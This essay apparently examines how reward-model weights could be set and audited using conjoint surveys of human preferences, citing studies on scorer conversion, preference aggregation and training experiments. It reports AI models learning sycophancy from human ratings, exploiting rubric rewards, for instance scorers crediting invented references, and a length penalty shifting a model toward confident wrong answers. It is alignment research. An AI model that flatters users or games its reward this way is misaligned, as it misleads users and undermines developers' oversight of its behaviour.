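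Interactions make nominal weights even harder to interpret. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) gave a reward model explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, along with terms that combined these measures with the model's representation of the text. The measures had weak effects individually, but their interactions influenced the model's preferences. An audit that reported only an average weight for length could miss that a model rewards long refusals and penalises long explanations.

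### What a mismatch proves

If people and a reward model weigh attributes differently, the survey may be at fault. Suppose the model gives a difference in accuracy five times the weight of a difference in length, while people's choices imply about equal weight for each. The auditor then marks the errors in the text, and people's weight for accuracy rises close to the model's. In that case, people had missed the errors in the original survey, and changing the reward model to match that survey would have made the model worse.

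Revel and colleagues had this problem with existing labels. Even after training, their reward model gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it ranked wrongly both times. Many of the human labels may have been wrong, or the two language models may have made similar errors in judging what is helpful and harmless. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness didn't favour either answer, so many of the disagreements were probably over close calls.

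Whom to survey also depends on what the reward model is for. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in Anthropic's data. An audit that surveyed Reddit users would therefore find fault with a reward model that suited Anthropic's annotators.

An auditor can compare a reward model's ratios with the range found across different groups of respondents and versions of the questionnaire. Ratios within that range are no cause for concern. If the model rewards padding but people dislike it in every version, the model's weight on padding is almost certainly wrong.

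A match can also be misleading, because a reward model trained on people's choices can learn their mistakes. Sharma and colleagues wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions, some correcting the user and others agreeing convincingly. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the false answer above a helpful correction 45% of the time. People who couldn't look anything up usually preferred the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. An audit that relied only on their choices could pass a reward model that shared their errors. To audit accuracy, the auditor therefore needs to check the facts independently as well as survey people.

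## If people's weights were put into a reward model, would the trained model follow them?

Even with a careful survey, independently checked facts and usable part-worths, a developer must convert the part-worths into the scorers' units and decide what to do where people disagree. The language model may then learn to raise its reward in ways nobody intended.

### From part-worths to reward weights

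To convert a part-worth into a reward weight, the developer runs the scorer on the survey's own answers and calculates

$$w = \frac{\text{part-worth of the high level over the low level}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}},$$

where $s_{\text{high}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$ are the scorer's average outputs at the two levels.

Suppose the long answers in the sourcing survey had been 250 words instead of 200, and length still had a part-worth of 0.41. The short answers were 50 words, so a scorer that counts words would need a weight of 0.41/(250 − 50), or about 0.002 per word. A 1,000-word answer would then gain 1.95 over a 50-word one, about twice what an answer can gain from citing sources. A scorer that uses the natural logarithm of length gives the same credit for every doubling. The logarithms of 250 and 50 differ by 1.61, so its weight would be 0.41/1.61, or 0.25 per unit of log length, and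 the 1,000-word answer would gain only 0.76. Both scorers fit the survey equally well because it tested only two lengths.

Developers often standardise scores by dividing them by their standard deviation in a reference set of answers. Each weight must then be multiplied by the same standard deviation. If log length has a standard deviation of 0.6, its weight of 0.25 becomes 0.15. If 30% of the reference answers cite sources, a 0-or-1 sourcing score has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the part-worth of 0.99 becomes a weight of 0.45. A developer who instead multiplied the standardised scores by the raw values, 0.99 for sourcing and 0.41 for length, would overweight length relative to sourcing by about a quarter.

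The reference set also has to stay fixed. If the model in training starts writing answers of more uniform length and the standard deviation of log length falls from 0.6 to 0.3, rescaling by the new value would double the reward for each unit of log length.

The developer also has to choose the overall size of the weights, which the survey can't determine. This size affects the trained model even when every ranking stays the same, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). Suppose the original language model cites sources in 30% of its answers, and sourced answers are otherwise no different. With a weight of 0.99, the formula for the ideal trained model raises that share to 54% if $\beta$ is 1, 76% if it is 0.5, and over 99.9% if it is 0.1. Only 73% of people in the survey chose the sourced answer, so training with a small $\beta$ can turn a moderate majority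 preference into something the model does almost every time, even if the weights are measured perfectly.

### When the scorer or the prompt doesn't match the survey

The conversion assumes that the scorer responds to what respondents perceived. Suppose respondents saw genuine sources, but the scorer only checks whether an answer contains something that looks like a reference. The scorer works perfectly on the survey's answers, but in training it also gives the full 0.99 to an answer with invented references. The survey data would not reveal this problem.

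Dividing a part-worth by the difference in a scorer's output gives weak scorers large weights. If completeness has a part-worth of 0.8 but the scorer's output differs by only 0.2 between complete and incomplete answers, the weight is 4. Anything else that raises the output by 0.2, such as a longer introduction, then adds as much reward as real completeness. A very large converted weight is therefore a sign that the scorer needs improvement.

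Gaebler and colleagues first built a sycophancy scorer that looked for features such as praise, but praise can be deserved. They replaced it with a test of whether the model's judgment changes when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt. Applying weights from a survey about excessive flattery to the first scorer would have trained a model to withhold deserved compliments.

Scorers with the same name can also measure different things if they were built differently. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had two language models write contrasting examples of six concepts from identical prompts. They used each set of examples to find the concept's direction in a reward model's internal representation. The two models' directions for a concept had an average cosine of 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated,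 compared with about 0.95 for directions from two halves of one model's examples. The two directions for creativity were almost the same. For repetition the cosine was −0.25, so a scorer built from one model's examples would partly reverse the scores of one built from the other's, even though both sets of examples looked correct.

Even with a good scorer, one weight may not suit every prompt. Suppose sources have a part-worth of 1.8 in answers to medical questions and 0.2 in birthday messages, while extra length is worth 0.41 in both. A developer who averages the two part-worths for sources would give them a weight of 1.0 everywhere. The reward model would then score a short birthday message with citations above a longer one without them, though people prefer the longer one. It would also undervalue sources in medical answers by nearly half.

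The survey therefore has to include several kinds of prompt, and the reward model needs weights that vary with them, perhaps through a gating network. Estimating separate weights for ten kinds of prompt takes about ten times as many choices, although a hierarchical model that shares information between them would need fewer. Gaebler and colleagues handle some of this variation in the scorers. For example, their scorer for critical feedback doesn't penalise a factual answer when nobody asked for criticism.

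### When people disagree

Suppose three people have part-worths of +3, −1 and −1 for flattery. The mean is +0.33, so a reward model that used it would encourage flattery, although two of the three people dislike it. The median is −1. A logit model fitted to their pooled choices would estimate about −0.01, because the first person picks the flattering answer 95% of the time and the other two each pick it 27% of the time, which averages to just under 50%.

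Political scientists have argued about a similar problem with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference.

For example, suppose three people choose between pairs of answers that vary at random in accuracy, sourcing and flattery, with two equally common levels of each. One person always picks the more flattering answer and looks at the other attributes only to break ties. The other two compare accuracy first, then sourcing, and pick the less flattering answer only if both are tied. For the first person, flattery raises an answer's chance of being chosen by 50 percentage points. For each of the others, it lowers the chance by only 12.5 points, because accuracy or sourcing usually decides the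 choice. The average effect is +8.3 points, even though two of the three people prefer less flattery.

Bansak and colleagues' defence of the AMCE makes sense for elections, where a candidate benefits from more votes, whoever casts them. But a developer deciding whether an assistant should flatter people by default also needs to know how many people would object, which the AMCE doesn't measure.

Averaging part-worths also gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, because their part-worths are larger. The person with the +3 might like flattery only mildly but make random errors a third as large as the others'. On the others' scale, that person's weight would be +1 and the mean would be −0.33. To give everyone equal influence, the developer can rescale each person's part-worths to the same total size before averaging. This removes differences in consistency, but also real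 differences in how strongly people feel about AI answers as a whole.

Taking a majority vote on each attribute separately doesn't always work either. Suppose two people want long, casual answers with lists. A third wants long, formal prose, a fourth wants short, casual prose, and a fifth wants short, formal answers with lists. Majorities favour long over short, casual over formal, and lists over prose. Yet a long, casual answer with lists gives each of the last three people only one of the three things they want. If all three attributes matter equally to them, these three, who are most of the group, would prefer the opposite, a short, formal answer in prose.

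The developer should look at how much people's weights for an attribute vary before choosing a single weight, because there is no formula for these cases. When nearly everyone's weight has the same sign, the mean and the median will usually lead to similar models. When the signs differ, as with flattery, it may be better to leave the attribute out of the shared reward and let users ask for it.

### Separating shared weights from personal ones

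Personal weights would avoid the need to compromise, if developers could estimate them. Eldagla and colleagues developed Reward Basis Decomposition to find out whether a data set contains enough information to do so. It splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V\,(\bar{w} + \delta_u).$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is the list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent an answer, and $V$ holds a small set of directions that serve as scorers. The shared weights are $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is person $u$'s deviation from them. Weights can be positive or negative, so a single direction can represent something one person likes and another dislikes. An earlier method, LoRe, required non-negative weights, so it needed two opposite directions to represent this.

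In a test on 60 simulated people with preset preferences, the method predicted 91% of new choices when it used each person's own weights and 52% when it used one set of weights for everyone.

Eldagla and colleagues found no detectable benefit from adding personal deviations to the shared weights for real people. They studied 200 people from Community Alignment, a large preference data set, who had a median of 225 answer pairs each. The shared weights predicted choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model. Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and the result was the same for people with at least 200 pairs. For newcomers, a deviation learned from five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points because it mostly captured noise.

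Personal weights also gave no benefit on the PRISM data. To check whether the method could have found one, the researchers planted opposing preferences for two groups of people in the data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method would have detected strong differences of that kind.

Weaker differences between people could still exist. The method matched only about half of the artificial people to their own planted tastes, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu's analysis of PRISM found that people vary in how much they value length. The pairs in both data sets also came from ordinary comparisons rather than a conjoint design. If few pairs differ mainly in flattery, hundreds of choices may reveal little about someone's taste for it. For now, developers with only ordinary comparison data have good reason to start with shared weights, while those with a conjoint survey should test personal weights on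 new choices before using them.

### What happened when researchers changed the weights

The best evidence that changing named weights changes a trained model comes from Gaebler and colleagues. They had Claude Opus 4.7 derive 329 criteria from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its model should behave. About 60% of the criteria concern being helpful or avoiding harm.

The researchers revised the list so that each criterion covers one behaviour and a higher score always means more of it. For example, they scored liberal and conservative argument separately, so that an answer that argues strongly for both sides gets different scores from one that argues for neither. They used only 89 of the 329 criteria because many rarely distinguished between the answers in their experiments.

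The researchers then estimated starting weights for three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B). Each model read the whole constitution and picked the best of several candidate answers, then the best of those remaining, until it had ranked them all. It also scored the answers on the 89 criteria. They fitted weights to the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which applies the logit formula to each successive pick.

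To train a model, they changed some weights, selected the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate those answers. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so differences between the trained models came from the weights.

To shift political lean, the researchers raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, or did the reverse. The training questions covered 18 groups of American political issues. All three models moved in the intended direction, including on seven groups they had kept out of training. The gap between the most liberal and most conservative versions was comparable to the range across existing models from different developers.

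To test helpfulness, the researchers chose requests where the more helpful of two existing answers was also less safe. Raising the weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful and more harmful, so the developer could choose the balance between helpfulness and safety but couldn't avoid the trade-off. The two sets of weights worked largely independently. Changing political lean had little effect on harmfulness, although a higher weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative versions more liberal, especially for Gemma.

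The fitted weights also exposed a fault. Gemma's weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution it had just read discourages sycophancy. Qwen's weight was close to zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. In an ordinary reward model, this fault could easily have gone unnoticed among thousands of unnamed coefficients.

Gaebler and colleagues corrected the reward by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy and for its opposite, disagreeing with users merely to seem independent. They then asked the trained models to rate texts that the user claimed to like or dislike. The stronger the penalty, the less the rating depended on the user's opinion. This held for arguments as well as for the poems and mathematical solutions used in training. Some dependence remained, partly because the sycophancy scorer made mistakes. Even with a huge penalty, a sycophantic answer can be favoured if the scorer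 mistakenly gives it a low sycophancy score.

Another experiment suggests that a fixed list of attributes can filter out some prejudices. The researchers altered job-recommendation data to favour gender stereotypes, then used it to fit both ordinary reward models and weighted sums of criteria. Models trained with the ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with the weighted sums picked up little. One criterion measured whether the model treated men and women differently, but none measured which of them benefited, so no set of weights could directly reward a stereotype. A conjoint survey would limit the effect of respondents' prejudices in a similar way, as long as its attributes didn't indirectly encode them.

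No people supplied the weights. AI models made the rankings, and the researchers decided what to change. The study therefore supports the step from weights to behaviour but does not test whether a survey can find the right weights. The changes were also large. The smallest political adjustment raised the value of a one-point lead in conservative over liberal argument by half a standard deviation of the whole reward. A survey might move the ratio of sources to length from 2.5 to 3.9, and nobody has tested whether a model would reliably follow such a small change.

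### When one weight moves another attribute

Gaebler and colleagues only selected among existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model keeps writing new ones, so it has far more opportunity to exploit the reward. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge this and cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* as evidence that models can exploit such rubrics.

Some side effects occur even when every scorer works, because attributes tend to appear together. If the scores of the original model's answers follow a joint normal distribution, the ideal trained model's average scores shift by

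$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\Sigma\, w,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each attribute varies and how the attributes vary together.

Suppose length and hedging (phrases like "probably" and "I'm not certain") each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The developer gives length a weight of −0.3 and hedging no weight, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Length falls by 0.6 standard deviations, as intended, but hedging also falls by 0.3. To keep hedging where it was, the developer would have to give it a weight of +0.15, and length would then fall by only 0.45.

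The side effect is harmless if people don't care about hedging, but if they value it and the survey left it out, training removes something they value. In this simple case, putting both attributes in the reward with the weights people give them would solve the problem. Omitting an attribute from a survey can therefore be worse than measuring it roughly.

Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift "reward bias substitution" when correcting one unwanted attribute pushes the model towards another without improving its answers overall. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, by reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in an answer. A developer whose survey showed that people want shorter answers might apply a similar penalty. The table compares the model trained without a penalty to the one trained with the largest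 penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model gave shorter answers, as intended, but became more confident and less accurate. Training without the length penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models favour the resulting confident tone.

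They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Their proof uses four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, but a different language model at the start of training. Every test on the fixed answers gives the same results in all four cases, but after training, one model improves without side effects, one improves with a side effect, one swaps one fault for another, and one gets worse.

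Their experiments with published corrections support the same conclusion. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a benchmark from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on corrections, and none reported enough to show that a correction had removed a fault rather than moved it.

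A conjoint audit on prepared answers has the same limitation, so it has to continue after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend starting from at least two different language models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in what the trained models write. A developer with survey weights can also have people compare answers from before and after training. If the weights predict that 60% will prefer the new answers but only 45% do, the model has probably become worse in some way that the survey or the scorers missed.

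### Which weights should count?

A trained model could follow people's weights exactly and still harm them. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. People rated the endorsing model's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A conjoint survey that included agreement with the user as an attribute would probably give it a positive part-worth, and training would then make the model agree with users more.

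The size of the preference is uncertain because the experiment had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval, so they compared a flattering model with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the flattering model's higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being condemned rather than a liking for flattery.

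The case for using people's choices anyway is that they may be a better guide to what is good for people than anyone else's judgment. People know their own circumstances, and choosing forces them to make trade-offs that a questionnaire about ideals lets them avoid. Someone who says they want blunt criticism may only think they should want it. If a user prefers a warm, wordy assistant, a developer who dislikes that style has no obvious right to overrule them.

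This argument is strong for length and tone, where the user bears nearly all the consequences and can tell what they are getting. It is much weaker for sycophancy, because the other person in the conflict has no say in the rating and users may not realise that the model would have taken their side whatever they had done. Participants often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair. They seem to have valued it partly for a quality it lacked, so their ratings are poor evidence that they wanted agreement for its own sake.

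Considered statements could help here, because people can use them to disown a choice. Someone may enjoy being told they are right and still want an adviser who would tell them when they are wrong. Written judgments also contain information that a bare choice leaves out. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading AI judges of the time gave flawed explanations for roughly 20% to 30% of the picks that matched people's. Rewarding judges for matching people's written criticisms as well as their picks made the judges more accurate.

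However, a general statement like "I want honest advice" doesn't show how much kindness someone would give up for honesty, and people may say it because it sounds good. Cheng and colleagues don't report asking participants which model they would want after learning how it worked, although they suggest that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy. A conjoint survey could test this by telling a random half of respondents that one of the two advisers sides with everyone who consults it. If the part-worth of agreement stayed positive in the informed group, people would really value agreement. If it turned negative, the informed weight would be the better one to use, since it would still come from choices rather than general statements.

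Developers have the strongest case for overriding both people's choices and their statements when an answer could harm someone outside the survey, or when respondents can't judge the facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that market pressure won't correct sycophancy, because users return to the models that flatter them. But overrides give developers a lot of power. As in the experiment on political lean, a developer who can reduce sycophancy can use the same method to make a model more conservative or more liberal, and users might never notice.

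Gaebler and colleagues tested a limited override. They decided in advance which criteria were desirable and which were not, then let the data set the size of each weight but not reverse its sign. They exempted the two political criteria, whose weights could take either sign. Under such a rule, a developer could use a survey to set how much honesty counts against brevity without ever having to reward dishonesty.

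If a developer wants to remove an attribute altogether, it is safer to estimate its weight along with the others and then set it to zero than to fix it at zero from the start. In ordinary preference data, for example, warm answers also tend to agree with the user. If the developer fixes the weight on agreement at zero before fitting the others, the weight on warmth will include some of the effect of agreement, and the model may still become sycophantic. Conjoint data largely avoid this problem.

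The three approaches suit different attributes. Informed choices are the best basis for setting weights for length, tone and other attributes that mainly affect the user. Statements are most useful for finding choices people might take back, which a further survey can test. For factual accuracy and harm to others, the developer should set limits that no survey result can override, and publish each limit next to the weight people gave, so outsiders can see where the developer overruled the survey and by how much.
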